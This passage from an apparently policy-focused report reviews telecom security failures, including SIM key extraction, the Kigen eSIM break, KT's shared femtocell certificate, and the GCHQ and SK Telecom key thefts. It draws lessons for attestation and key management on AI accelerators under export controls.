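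The major operators fixed the flaw gradually from 2003, through the normal replacement of cards, by issuing SIMs with better processors that did not have to split the table. Some operators already had a quicker protection, which alerted them when two cards with the same identity appeared on their networks. The alerts did not protect Ki, but they made a stolen Ki less useful, and operators could introduce them without replacing cards.

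In 2010, Zhou and colleagues tested four cards from the next generation. The cards still ran the original COMP128, but their newer processors made them immune to IBM's attack. Three also had defences against the 1998 attack, and two of those were immune to it.

The researchers extracted the key from every card using standard power analysis, the method that had failed for IBM. The two less protected cards took hundreds of measurements and the other two took thousands, so the attack needed between a few minutes and a couple of hours with each card. The cards' locks did not stop it, because power analysis works with random challenges, which look like normal ones, and needs too few of them to reach a typical limit. One defence happened to slow the researchers down because a random step in it misaligned the measurements.

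Each generation of cards therefore resisted the attack that broke the other. Zhou and colleagues told the operators before publishing, and reported that updates protecting against power analysis were "under development (or maybe already deployed)".

3G and 4G cards should have protected their keys better. Their algorithm, MILENAGE, was public. Rambus, a company that sells side-channel protection, quotes MILENAGE co-designer Helena Handschuh as saying it was built around the Advanced Encryption Standard partly to resist side channels. Researchers had spent a decade working out how to protect that cipher in small devices. COMP128, by contrast, was poorly suited to masking because of its large tables.

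Liu, Yu and colleagues, in *Small Tweaks do Not Help* (2015), tested eight commercial cards, five for 3G and three for 4G, from a variety of operators and manufacturers. They found no particular protection against power analysis on any of them, and extracted the keys from all eight. All eight cards had the secret operator value that MILENAGE allows, which made very little difference. Three cards took 10 minutes each. The other five took between 60 and 80 minutes, because their operators had also kept some normally public settings secret.

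3G added a check in which the SIM tests whether a challenge is genuine before answering, but this didn't help either. The SIM has to use its key to make that check, so it has already leaked information by the time it rejects a false challenge.

In *Cloning 3G/4G SIM Cards With A PC And An Oscilloscope*, presented at the Black Hat security conference, Yu (2015) made calls from a duplicate card and used one to reset the password of the payment app Alipay. The team had told the operators beforehand and, in the same words as the earlier study, described upgrades as "under development (or maybe already deployed)". That wording shows how little an outsider can find out about a repair made by issuing different cards. Liu and colleagues were careful not to claim that their cards were typical of those in use. *How Deep Learning Helps Compromising USIM* (2020) again targeted MILENAGE cards and noted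 that SIM-based authentication keeps the same main structure in 4G and 5G.

Cost explains much of this record. SIM makers sold roughly 380 million cards in 2001 for about $1.4 billion, or less than $4 each. Yu argued that such cheap devices get little money for security evaluation, even though their numbers make the potential losses large. SIMs were also rarely certified, and certification itself left gaps. Zhou and colleagues noted that a draft American standard for cryptographic devices made its section on non-invasive attacks essentially optional.

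An AI accelerator costs thousands of times as much as a SIM, so its maker can afford a proper evaluation. Protecting the identity key should also have little effect on performance, because the chip uses the key only occasionally and the circuits that do the AI calculations do not need masking. However, an attacker may have much more time with an AI chip than with a SIM. The slowest of these SIM attacks took a couple of hours. A defence that makes an attack take a thousand times longer is excellent for a SIM, because its owner will soon notice it is missing, but it is less useful against someone who can keep an AI chip for years and has bought several spares.

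### What a trusted execution environment adds

The operator of an ordinary machine could change the software after the attestation report is produced, or read the customer's data out of memory. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that prevents both. The processor encrypts the area's memory with keys that the operating system never holds and blocks other software from altering it, so the measurements in the report remain valid after the program has started.

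*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) attributes the appeal of secure enclaves to a division of roles. The cloud company runs the chip, the processor's maker secures it, and the customer controls the data, so the customer no longer has to trust the cloud company with the data. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of the technology, cautions that attestation proves what code the machine loaded, but not that the code is correct.

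AI accelerators depend on this technology in the processors around them. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that a GPU's confidential mode works only alongside an Intel or AMD central processor with a protected area of its own. The protected program runs on the central processor and sends encrypted work to the GPU. A careful customer therefore checks one report for the central processor and another for the GPU, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes. The reports come from chips made by different companies, and a weakness in one chip can undermine the other's report.

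### Attestation keys in server memory

In 2025, three sets of findings showed that this dependence was a real problem. Wiretap and Battering RAM applied to Intel servers with an older type of memory, and TEE.fail extended the Wiretap work to the current type. All three required physical access to the connection between the processor and its memory.

In the most serious result, from *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines with trusted status. They could then sign false reports that a verifier would accept. They also passed Nvidia's GPU attestation while running the work with no protection. On AMD's latest server processors, they extracted a program's signing key from inside the protected area.

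The failed assumption was as much about cost as about cryptography. An earlier study had put the price of the equipment at about $170,000, and companies that relied on the technology often argued that these attacks could only be done in specialised laboratories. Chuang and colleagues carried out such an attack for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment. They also needed control of the machine's operating system, which an owner already has.

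The vendors accepted weaker memory encryption in order to protect the roughly one terabyte of memory that servers needed. Earlier protected areas on personal computers covered up to 512 megabytes. Intel has indicated that it cannot change the encryption on existing processors with an update, so a full repair requires new hardware. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the researchers recommended software countermeasures, which were likely to be expensive, and that there was no evidence of anyone using the attack outside the laboratory.

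A stolen attestation key can do more damage than a stolen Ki. Each Ki belongs to one subscriber, so a copied SIM can impersonate only that subscriber, and the operator may notice two cards with the same identity. A cloud customer checking a server usually wants to know only that it is genuine, so an attacker can use one extracted key to pass off any number of fake machines as genuine. Customers can't spot the duplicates because they have no shared record of the reports they receive. Extracting one machine's key can therefore amount to a class break, at least until the maker revokes the key.

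Attackers can sometimes extract keys without physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes recovering the root attestation secret of one generation of AMD server processors using only software. The next section covers a software compromise of an eSIM chip.

### Physical attacks as somebody else's problem

Both processor makers replied on 28 October 2025. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are outside the scope of its protection. Intel said in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research does not change its earlier statement to the same effect. SecurityWeek noted that both companies had responded the same way to Wiretap and Battering RAM.

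Schneier objected that physical access was "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The AMD primer, by contrast, lists the machine's host among the parties a user must trust not to attack the silicon, and argues that the 2025 findings "confirm rather than refute" the decision to exclude physical attacks.

The primer is right about what AMD promised, but users plainly expected more. Chuang and colleagues examined blockchain services that let anyone, anywhere, join the network by presenting a valid attestation. Several of these services had adopted protected hardware so that they would not have to trust the people running the machines, despite the exclusion in the vendors' documents.

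An export authority could easily make the same mistake. Like Nvidia, the processor makers exclude from their threat models the person an export check is meant to catch, a holder who may be evading the rules.

Some services have reacted by checking who has the machine. Chuang and colleagues report a move towards evidence that a processor is in a secure cloud facility and lists of individual processors known to be in safe places. An attestation report contains no evidence about the physical security of the machine's surroundings, so *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes pairing it with a second statement signed by the cloud provider. In *TEE Anchor* (2026), an organisation endorses the machines it physically controls, so that an attacker cannot pass off a machine elsewhere as one of them.

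These schemes protect customers from outsiders who impersonate a trustworthy host. They rely on the host being honest, and TEE Anchor's threat model explicitly assumes that the attacker cannot reach the organisation's own machines. That works for chips at a well-known cloud company, but those are the chips an export authority worries about least. For other chips, the reasoning is circular, because the proposed location checks use a chip's key to locate the chip, while these schemes use the machine's location to decide whether to trust its key.

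### Tamper-resistant enclosures

The obvious alternative is a tamper-resistant device, one from which an attacker cannot readily extract the key. The best example in *Tamper Resistance* is the IBM 4758, a module that banks used in the early 2000s to protect customers' PINs. Its sensitive parts sat inside metal shielding, surrounded by a membrane with a fine pattern of conducting lines. Cutting into the module was very likely to break a line, which would make the module erase its keys. The shielding and a filter on the power supply blocked the side channels.

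IBM reached this design after a long series of failures. Early modules had switches on the lid, so attackers cut through the casing. Makers added light sensors and tilt switches, but a maintenance engineer could disable them on one visit and take the keys on the next. Makers then set the electronics in hard epoxy. A patient attacker could scrape it away, so they embedded wires in the epoxy to detect scraping. As recently as 2018, a researcher exposed a working chip protected by such wires.

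The 4758 was the first commercial product to pass the US government's highest level of evaluation for tamper resistance. Ross Anderson's group at Cambridge tried hard to break into it between 2000 and 2005 and never found a way through the hardware. But they found that the banking software on most of these modules leaked PINs or keys when given the right sequence of legitimate commands. Anderson concludes that the best modules withstand all known physical attacks, and fail only when people run insecure software on them or connect them to insecure equipment.

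This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from small modules that did modest amounts of computing. An AI accelerator gives off hundreds of watts of heat, which its owner has to carry away, and exchanges enormous amounts of data with the machines around it, so a sealed enclosure would have to allow for both. Makers could enclose only the part that holds the identity key, which would be much easier, but this would leave the AI calculations and the host server's memory as exposed as before.

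Anderson describes a huge gap between the highest level of the American certification scheme and the one below it, where experts could often break certified devices easily. If a rule required "certified tamper resistance" without naming the level, a device certified only at the lower level could satisfy it.

Making a key-erasing alarm more sensitive helps it catch more attacks but also causes more false alarms, most often because of temperature. Aircraft holds can fall to −40°C, and some modules that Anderson's group bought online had erased themselves by the time they arrived. A bank can load a new key into an erased module, but this may be impossible for an accelerator whose identity is fixed at manufacture. From a distance, an honest owner's chip that cold has disabled also looks the same as one that a smuggler broke while trying to open it. Any rule relying on such alarms would need a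 way to tell the two apart, presumably by having someone examine the chip.

### Tamper evidence and inspection

A tamper-evident device has to show that someone got in, even if it can't keep them out. Governments once sent paper codes in "tattle-tale containers" so that the recipient could discard the codes if the container showed signs of having been opened. The method suits secrets that are easy to replace and that someone will check for tampering before use.

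AI chips meet neither condition very well. If a holder extracts a key the week after an inspection, the key works until the next visit, and the inspector finds the evidence only by seeing that chip. Good seals would not have exposed the smuggler in Malaysia either, because the chips were intact when the inspectors saw them.

The inspector also has to recognise what the evidence means. Banks used to send a guard with the engineer who serviced a security module, expecting the guard to notice drilling or cutting. Anderson thinks it "a bit much" to expect this of a minimum-wage guard watching a specialist work with unfamiliar equipment. An export inspector would need training, a reliable record of how an untouched chip looks, and the ability to examine chips inside running servers.

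The most serious limit of tamper evidence is that some attacks leave no trace. The SIM researchers measured the card's power use without opening it, and the 2025 server attacks did not require opening the processor either. Tamper evidence on the chip's package would therefore not have revealed any of the key extractions described so far in this section, except the attacks on security modules. It works better against attacks that involve opening the package, where it can at least deter a holder who expects another inspection.

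### Recognising a chip by its physical characteristics

The third proposal identifies a chip without a stored key. No two chips are manufactured exactly alike, and Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026), propose using the differences as a fingerprint because someone with physical access may be able to extract the key on which a location check depends. A verifier would compare a GPU's measured characteristics with an earlier record, so there would be no stored secret for the holder to copy.

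In small-scale tests, the proof of concept re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy. This shows that the differences between chips are measurable and were stable enough, at least during the tests, to tell one GPU from another. It is weaker evidence of how the method would perform across a national fleet. If n independent trials produce no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A hundred flawless trials would thus be compatible with a 3% error rate, which would mean 3,000 errors each time the authority checked 100,000 chips.

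If the verifier fails to recognise a genuine chip, an honest owner comes under suspicion, and if it accepts the wrong chip, a smuggler gets away with a substitution. An authority could require a closer match to catch more substitutions, but the verifier would then reject more genuine chips.

Tee and Happel's accuracy figure measures how well the method tells GPUs apart, but does not show how well it would work against a holder trying to make a different machine pass as the missing chip. Anyone relying on fingerprints would need independent teams to try this with the hardware in their possession and plenty of time, as Anderson's group had with the 4758. Anyone relying on them would also need to know whether a fingerprint survives years of heavy use, a repair or a change of cooling system.

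Someone would have to record each fingerprint while the chip was still in trusted custody, probably at the factory. For chips already sold, the record would be only as reliable as the circumstances in which it was made. A fingerprint can also replace only part of attestation. It might show which GPU is responding, but not what software it is running, so a usage limit would still depend on signed measurements and the key that signs them.

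## Device certificates that were trusted too widely

The damage from a stolen key depends on who accepts it. A copied Ki works with one operator, on one subscriber's account, but a key backed by a device certificate can work much more widely, because certificates are meant to let parties trust a device they have never dealt with. Two telecom failures of this kind came to light in 2025. In one, operators in several countries accepted a key that researchers had extracted from a single eSIM chip. In the other, the South Korean operator KT had put the same certificate in all of its femtocells, which are small base stations in homes and offices that connect to the operator's network over the internet.

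### Certificate chains

Checking a device certificate means following its chain of signatures up to a trusted root certificate, as Nvidia's verifier does, and confirming that no certificate in the chain has expired. The GSM Association (GSMA) runs the certificate scheme for consumer eSIMs. Its certificate issuer signs a certificate for each approved chip maker, which then signs one for every chip it produces.

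An operator that holds the root certificate can recognise a chip from any approved maker as genuine without keeping a list of chips. But it will also accept a thief who has the key from any one of those chips.

Stealing a key does more harm higher up the certificate chain, but both of the 2025 failures involved the device's own key. Device keys are the least powerful kind but the easiest to reach, because the devices are out in the world. The harm from a stolen device key depends mostly on how many devices share it, how many parties accept it and how long they keep accepting it.

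### The Kigen eUICC

A physical SIM reaches the customer with Ki already inside. With an eSIM, the customer already owns the chip, and the operator sends it the subscription, including Ki and other operator secrets, over the internet. The operator's download server therefore checks the chip's certificate, then encrypts the subscription so that only that chip can read it. Even the customer is not supposed to see the contents.

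In March 2025 Security Explorations, a research lab, told the Irish company Kigen that it had extracted the private key identifying one of Kigen's eUICC chips. The work had taken about eight months, according to the lab's *eSIM security*. Software on a computer could then take the chip's place. The lab bought subscriptions from operators including AT&T, Vodafone, Orange, China Mobile and T-Mobile, and used that one identity to download them in readable form.

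The lab used only subscriptions it had paid for. It noted that subscriptions other customers had already downloaded should be out of reach, because the first download ties a subscription to one chip. But one stolen identity still exposed secrets that operators had expected certified hardware to protect, and the lab could alter a subscription and install it on another chip without the operator being able to tell.

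None of the download servers seemed to react, although a single chip was apparently collecting subscriptions from operators in several countries. No one operator could see the whole pattern. But the lab also put identical copies of its own Orange subscription on two chips in Poland, which one operator could have caught by itself. Calls and texts went only to whichever phone had connected last, and the other phone showed no sign that anything was wrong. Some operators had alerts for duplicate SIMs as early as 2002.

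Every chip in this system is supposed to have its own key, so the Kigen case is different from a shared password. The mistake was assuming that no eUICC would ever be compromised. Security Explorations saw no basis for extending an operator's trust beyond its own network. That is a reasonable complaint, but the wide trust also allows customers to change operators without changing chips.

### A warning from 2019

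The lab got in through Java Card, a reduced version of Java that lets SIMs run small applications. An application that performs illegal operations may be able to read other software's memory on the card. The main protection is bytecode verification, which checks the compiled application for such operations before it runs. Many card chips are thought too small to run this check, so whoever loads an application is expected to verify it on another computer first.

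In *Security Issues regarding GSMA eSIMs / eUICCs + Javacard* (2025), Harald Welte, a telecom engineer who blogs as laforge, explains why this arrangement once made sense. Java Card came from banking, where the bank that issues a card is the only party that can load applications onto it and has every reason to check them. A physical SIM with one operator works the same way. An eSIM chip can hold subscriptions from several operators, each with its own keys for loading applications, so each operator depends on all the others to run the check honestly. Welte adds that hundreds, if not thousands, of virtual operators (companies that sell service on other operators' networks) exist around the world, all subject to pressure from their own governments.

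Security Explorations had reported such flaws in 2019. Oracle, which owns Java Card, called them "security concerns" and said they did not affect its production version, according to The Hacker News' *eSIM Vulnerability* (2025). Six years later, the lab argued that the Kigen attack exploited the same underlying confusion between data types, though it acknowledged that others might call this a new flaw. Kigen told the lab that it had written its Java Card software from scratch and that its team had not known about the 2019 findings. The lab replied that it had contacted Kigen through a web form in November 2020.

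Welte puts much of the blame on Oracle and on Gemalto, which also had a SIM card affected in 2019, because playing down the findings made it less likely that the people responsible for eSIM would hear about them. He also thinks that anyone who knew about both the 2019 findings and the move to shared chips should have seen the problem coming. That is easier to say in hindsight, but both facts were public for years.

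### What the certification covered

Kigen's chip had passed a security certification. GSMA requires eUICCs to reach at least level 4 under Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, and Infineon, which made the silicon, advertises a higher level for the product line. The lab counted a dozen protections on the card, including countermeasures against side channels and barriers between applications, but none of them stopped the attack.

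Security Explorations asked GSMA how the chip could have passed certification. According to the lab's *GSMA Inquiry Around eUICC / eSA Certification Scheme*, GSMA's staff replied that the vulnerabilities "were not within the scope of the initial programme" and that GSMA was reconsidering the scope. None of GSMA's eSIM specifications required bytecode verification at the time, so a testing laboratory could have met every requirement of the scheme and still approved a chip with this flaw.

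GSMA denied that all eSIMs were vulnerable, saying that some makers add their own protections. The lab's results give this some support. The method it had used on Kigen's chip did not directly apply when it tried a chip from another maker, Giesecke+Devrient.

The lab also asked why certificates last longer than the certification behind them, which runs for five years. The certificate in Kigen's chip was valid for 100 years, and the one in Giesecke+Devrient's chip for 7,984 years. GSMA answered that chip makers' certificates were set to last as long as the devices, and that it could revoke a maker's certificate if necessary. But no phone lasts a century, so operators would keep accepting a stolen identity until someone noticed the theft and revoked the certificate. The lab did not know of any certificates that Kigen had revoked, and revoking them in bulk would have been difficult, for reasons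 covered in a later section.

### Kigen's account and the dispute over it

Kigen's bulletin *Patches Distributed and All Customers Notified* (9 July 2025) attributes the vulnerability to a standard test subscription that the industry uses to check that devices' radios comply with the rules. Older versions came with published keys for loading applications. An attacker needed those keys and physical access to the chip. Kigen said that most eUICCs were not vulnerable, because many cannot be forced into test mode or do not have the published keys. It had sent a patch to all its customers. Kigen later told The Hacker News that the problem was confined to one variant of its software, designed for development and testing.

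Security Explorations disagreed with nearly all of this. It considered the faulty Java Card software the real problem and the test subscription only the way in. It said the software flaw could affect all of Kigen's eSIM products if an attacker obtained loading keys another way, and it would not rule out an attack by text message. Later in July it found the same core flaw in another company's card that ran a different version of Kigen's software. It also wanted to test the patch, but Kigen gives patches only to customers. Kigen instead offered to collect the lab's cards by courier, patch them at its own secure facility and return them.

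The industry's guidance supports parts of both accounts. GSMA's *Preventing the misuse of an eUICC Profile* (2025) confirms that the attacker got in with published keys, but adds that any other subscription would have been just as vulnerable if an attacker knew its keys. It recommends that every Java Card application pass bytecode verification before installation.

Kigen is probably right that few chips in use were vulnerable to the attack the lab demonstrated. For operators, though, the share of vulnerable chips matters much less than whether there are any. If every operator accepts every valid chip, an attacker needs only one vulnerable chip and can choose which one to buy. The attacker then owns the chip, so the need for physical access is hardly a restriction.

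Some fixes came quickly. Kigen published its bulletin less than four months after the lab's first message, and said that its patch had already reached millions of eSIMs. GSMA replaced the test subscription in June 2025. But in July GSMA was still drafting specifications that would make bytecode verification compulsory. Welte wants GSMA to require chips to run the full check themselves, and to switch Java Card off in any chip that cannot.

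### KT's femtocells

The Kigen break was a research project on the lab's own subscriptions. At KT, criminals used a copied certificate to steal from customers.

KT began operating femtocells in November 2016 to cover places with weak signal (An, 2026, *Femtocell Hacking*). KT owned them, and its technicians installed them. A femtocell is hard to protect because it is part of the operator's network but sits in someone else's building. It uses a certificate to connect to the network and, once connected, carries subscribers' calls, texts and identifying numbers.

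The Asia Business Daily's *KT Failed to Report Discovery of 43 Servers Infected with Malicious Code* reported that government investigators found all the femtocells supplied to KT used the same certificate, which was valid for ten years. The manufacturer also gave certificates and the addresses of KT's servers to subcontractors with no system for keeping them secure. Anyone who had handled a unit or its software might therefore have been able to copy the certificate.

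The attackers copied credentials from lost KT equipment. South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC, 2026), found that they put the credentials into their own femtocells and had access to KT's network from 8 October 2024 to 5 September 2025. Nearby phones connected to these femtocells, which collected phone numbers, IMSIs and handset numbers. The attackers combined this data with names and birth dates to make small mobile payments in the victims' names, intercepting the confirmation codes that KT's network sent by call or text.

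After the certificate failed, encryption between the phone and the core network should still have kept the messages unreadable to a femtocell, but the investigators concluded that a false femtocell could disable it. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't urges KT to waive contract termination fees over hacking incident* (2025) also reports that KT had not turned encryption on for some devices.

The government's final report counted 22,227 users whose identifying numbers had leaked and 368 fraud victims, who lost KRW 243 million (about $170,000), according to The Asia Business Daily's *KT Femtocell Hacking*. The privacy regulator later put the number of people affected at 16,647, which, according to An, leaves out duplicates such as people with several lines. Neither figure covers the period before August 2024, for which KT had no payment records, so there may have been earlier victims.

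KT learned of the intrusion only after customers complained about fraudulent payments. It then searched more than 4 trillion connection records and identified 20 false femtocells, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KT Completes Micro-Payment Hacking Probe*. KT already had the data it needed to find them, but nobody was checking it.

Simple controls would have helped. Money Today's *One certificate allowed roaming through the communications network for 11 months* (2026) reported that KT accepted femtocell connections from other operators' networks and from abroad, and that its system for revoking or renewing certificates did not work. The Korea Times' *KT CEO apologizes for mismanagement of cellular base stations* (2025) reported that KT's chief executive had admitted to a parliamentary hearing that the company was poor at recovering inactive units. If each femtocell had had its own certificate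 and revocation had worked, KT could have cancelled the certificates of missing units without affecting the rest.

KT argued that nobody could easily have predicted that attackers would build their own femtocells. The regulator disagreed, because foreign cases and academic research had repeatedly shown the danger. *Connecting the Dots*, an unsigned technical analysis of the incident, cites researchers at the Korean university KAIST who took control of commercial femtocells and turned them into eavesdropping devices in 2014, two years before KT's rollout began. In July 2026 the regulator fined KT KRW 53.979 billion, more than 200 times what the fraud victims had lost.

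KT has since cut the validity of its femtocell certificates from ten years to one month and encrypted the private keys stored in the devices, according to *Connecting the Dots*. The paper treats the encryption as only a partial fix, because the program that decrypts the keys is in the same device, and argues that only a dedicated security chip would protect the keys properly.

### Femtocells from other suppliers

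KT may have been unusually careless, but other femtocells have related faults. *Small Cell, Big Risk* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, NDSS security conference, February 2026) examined four commercial 4G models. Its summary of results lists "credentials shared across devices" for all four. These were mainly the passwords for managing a femtocell, not the certificates that admit it to the network. Some were the same on every unit, and others could be worked out from details such as the serial number.

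The keys for joining the network were not much safer. The standard requires femtocells to keep the keys that identify their host in a removable smart card, much like a SIM, but all four models stored them in ordinary memory. One of the two models that could still connect to a live network authenticated itself with a pre-shared key and SIM-style authentication rather than certificates.

The sample of four models was small, some were bought second-hand, and Yang and colleagues could not tell whether the units had the latest software. They later tested two more models from a different family and again found predictable passwords. Traces in the software of the first four models pointed to 20 brands in total, so some of the faults may have spread through shared code. This is a less obvious kind of class break, because an operator that bought from two brands to spread its risk might have bought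 the same software twice.

The team also scanned the internet and found 86,108 devices that looked like femtocells. About 52,500 of them were at Korea Telecom addresses, which suggests roughly how many units KT had to manage. One manufacturer said it had fixed the flaws in its latest software, and 3GPP began work on security tests for 5G femtocells.

### One shared key or many

The difference between KT's arrangement and individual keys is easy to work out. Suppose that an operator has N devices, and that each has the same small chance p of someone extracting its key in a given period. If the extractions are independent, the chance that at least one key gets out is

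1 − (1 − p)^N

If a thief has an independent probability p of extracting the key from each of N devices, the probability of extracting at least one key is 1 − (1 − p)^N, whether or not the devices share a key. But a thief who extracts a shared key gets the identities of all N devices. The average number of identities exposed is therefore N × [1 − (1 − p)^N] with a shared key and only N × p with individual keys.

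*Connecting the Dots* reports that 157,000 KT femtocells had the same key. Apostol also reports a single shared key in *KT Telco Femtocell Flaws Exposed Customers to Fraud* and credits the finding to Yongdae Kim, a Korean security academic. The table uses KT's 157,000 for N and assumes, for illustration, that p is 1 in 100,000.

| | One shared key | One key per device |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one key gets out | 79% | 79% |
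| Average number of identities exposed | About 124,000 | 1.6 |
| Honest devices cut off by revoking one stolen key | All of them | None |

Individual keys limit what a thief gets from the first theft, though they don't prevent it. They also let the operator revoke one certificate without disconnecting paying customers. An operator with a shared key has a strong incentive to delay revocation, because it would cut those customers off.

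The calculation somewhat overstates the benefit of individual keys because it assumes that thefts are independent. If every device has the same design flaw, a thief who has extracted one key can probably extract the next more easily, but still has to obtain each device and repeat the work. An operator should also ask whether devices with individual certificates share any other secret. Security Explorations reported that Kigen's eUICCs shared a key even when sold under different brands.

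The table also omits how many parties accept each key. One KT certificate gave access to one operator's network. A Kigen identity belonged to a single chip, but any of GSMA's more than 500 member operators that offered eSIMs might have accepted it.

### What accelerator attestation needs

Nvidia has already applied the most basic lesson of the KT case by giving each GPU its own identity key. The Kigen case is more relevant to AI chips because it shows how much someone can do with a single device's key when many parties accept it.

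For accelerators, the harm a stolen key can do depends on what the verifier checks. A typical cloud customer will accept a key from any genuine chip, but an export authority needs to know which chip it is dealing with and who bought it. If the authority checks the certificate against its sales records, a stolen key can impersonate only the chip it came from. This requires a register of chips and owners, which is more work than holding a root certificate, but it makes each stolen key much less useful.

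Short validity would limit how long a stolen key is useful. A thief who copies a certificate at a random point in its life has, on average, half of its validity period left. That is five years for a ten-year certificate like KT's old one, and about two weeks for a one-month certificate. Short-lived certificates can work even though an accelerator's key is permanent, because the designer can issue new certificates for the same key. Expiry works even if nobody discovers the theft, whereas revocation, which Nvidia's verifier already checks for, works only after somebody does.

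This benefit disappears if the thief can renew the certificate, so the issuer has to require evidence beyond the old key. Frequent renewal also has drawbacks. A data centre with no internet connection would need another way to get certificates, and a failure of the renewal service could make many legitimate chips look suspect. Frequent renewal would also give the designer continuing power over chips it has already sold, which foreign buyers would not like. A validity period of several months might be a fair compromise, but the telecom cases do not show what the right period is.

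Detecting that one identity is being used in two places is harder for AI chips than for phones. A mobile operator sees every connection its subscribers make, but the duplicate subscription in Poland still went unnoticed. Cloud customers have no shared record of attestation reports, so somebody would have to collect the reports, or at least note which chip produced each one and when.

Such a register would need rules that allow for normal reuse, because one cloud GPU may serve many customers in a week. Reports on the same chip from customers in two countries at the same moment would clearly conflict, but reports from two customers in the same data centre on successive days would not. The register would also hold commercially sensitive information about who rents which chips, so companies would want to know who could read it. It would detect a copied key only if the original chip was still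 producing reports, so an authority would also have to follow up chips that stop reporting, as KT should have done with its missing femtocells.

Lastly, a verifier should treat certification as useful evidence that a laboratory looked for certain weaknesses in a certain product, not as proof that the chip is sound. Most buyers have no better evidence. Security Explorations complained that some eUICC makers would not sell samples to security researchers, so the certifying laboratory may be almost the only outsider to have examined those makers' chips.

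Problems arise when people rely on a certificate for more than the laboratory tested. KT held a Korean certification for information security and privacy, but it covered only some of the company's IT services and left out the mobile network that the attackers entered. The regulator recommended extending it. 3GPP had published security tests for ordinary base stations but none for the smaller femtocells, and Yang and colleagues suspect that this is why some femtocell products did not follow the standard. The Kigen card was also not the best-protected version of its hardware. Kigen told the lab that the card lacked an Infineon security feature that belonged to a different variant of the chip.

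An export rule that calls for certified chips should therefore name the exact hardware and software versions, the attacks tested and the approval's expiry date. It should also cover attacks by the chip's owner. The authority also needs a way to stop accepting a certified model when someone breaks its security. GSMA had no ready answer in June 2025, when the lab asked whether products that had already passed should be evaluated again. Its staff said that GSMA was "currently considering how to address the vulnerabilities".

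## Attacks on the organisations that hold the keys

The Ki in a SIM also exists outside the card. The operator keeps a copy in its home subscriber server, and the card maker usually has one too, at least for a short time. Someone who breaks into one of these companies can collect millions of keys without touching a phone, however well the chips are protected. Chip protection also doesn't stop a criminal from taking over a customer's number without the key, because the operator's staff can move the number to a different card.

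### SIM keys stolen in transit

When a card maker writes a Ki into each SIM, it has to send the operator a file listing the keys. The Intercept (2015) reported, from documents that Edward Snowden leaked, that Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, was collecting these files with help from its American counterpart, the NSA. In an April 2010 document, GCHQ staff wrote that many card makers sent the files by email or file transfer with weak encryption, "or occasionally with no encryption at all".

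GCHQ searched the email of people at card makers, operators and equipment companies. In one two-week trial it read the email of 130 people and obtained nearly 8,000 keys, about 60 per person. In another it obtained 85,000 keys from six email addresses, about 14,000 each, presumably because the employees using them handled whole batches. The agency collected millions of keys in three months. By June it had 300,000 from Somalia, although Somali operators were not on its list of interests. It shared these keys with the NSA.

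Anyone with a subscriber's Ki and a recording of the radio signal can decrypt the recorded calls, because each session key depends only on Ki and on RAND, which the network sends unencrypted. Decryption leaves no trace on the operator's network, and it works even on calls recorded before the Ki was stolen. Many internet services protect earlier sessions with forward secrecy, in which the two sides agree a temporary key for each session and then delete it, but mobile networks did not use it.

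The assumption that the route between card maker and operator was private proved false. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, told The Intercept that phone companies probably cared mainly about fraud. Eavesdropping by a spy agency doesn't leave an operator with unpaid calls, so the company best placed to protect the keys had little financial reason to do so.

### Gemalto's reply

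One of GCHQ's targets was Gemalto, which made about two billion SIMs a year for some 450 operators. GCHQ wrote in a slide that it believed it had the company's "entire network". Six days after the story appeared, Gemalto (2015) said it had reasonable grounds to believe the operation had "probably happened". It also said the intruders had reached only its office networks, where it did not store SIM keys, and could not have stolen keys on a massive scale.

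Gemalto made a good case that most of the keys came from elsewhere. It had never sold SIMs to four of the twelve operators named in the documents, including the Somali one. GCHQ attributed only 38 of 1,719 key exchanges, about 2%, to SIM suppliers. Gemalto had introduced a secure transfer system well before 2010 and was using it with operators in Pakistan, where GCHQ's automated collection had failed. But subscribers were just as exposed if their keys had leaked from the operator's side of the exchange.

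Gemalto's account of its own network was less convincing. Its security team had looked for the intrusion before the story appeared and found nothing. A week after publication, Gemalto linked the operation to two attacks it had detected in June and July 2010, when it did not know who was responsible. A search nearly five years after the event is weak evidence that nothing else happened.

Gemalto also said that only 2G users were at risk, because someone with a stolen 3G or 4G key could not connect to the network. This claim seems too strong. 3G's extra check stops false base stations, but a listener does not need to connect, and the 3G encryption key depends on the long-term key and a number sent in the clear. The listener would also need any secret algorithm settings the operator used, which may have been sent separately from the keys.

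Encrypting the transfers was a quick fix, and some companies had already done it, but the stolen keys stayed useful until subscribers changed their cards. Gemalto estimated that most 2G SIMs in the affected countries were prepaid cards that lasted three to six months. Customers with longer contracts had no reason to replace theirs, because nobody told them about the theft for almost five years.

### Twenty-seven million records at SK Telecom

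Intruders can also attack the operator's database directly. Intruders entered the network of SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, on 6 August 2021, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SKT ordered to waive termination fees over data breach* (2025). They took the subscriber data on 18 April 2025, more than three and a half years later. The data came to 9.82 gigabytes and included about 26.96 million IMSIs, covering nearly every customer.

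According to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Telecom Fined Record 134.8 Billion Won* (2025), South Korea's privacy regulator counted 23,244,649 affected users and 26,144,363 Ki values. There are probably fewer users than Ki values because some people have more than one line. SK Telecom had stored every Ki without encryption, although it knew that its rivals LG Uplus and KT had encrypted theirs since 2011 and 2014. KT's security had its own flaw, though, because it gave all its femtocells the same certificate.

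The intruders needed only remote access. SK Telecom ran its internet-facing, management and core systems as one network, and unnecessarily let management servers connect to the home subscriber server. It kept passwords in unencrypted files, and the home subscriber server released personal data without requiring a password. In November 2016 SK Telecom installed an operating system with a flaw for which a patch had come out the month before, and it still had not applied the patch in 2025.

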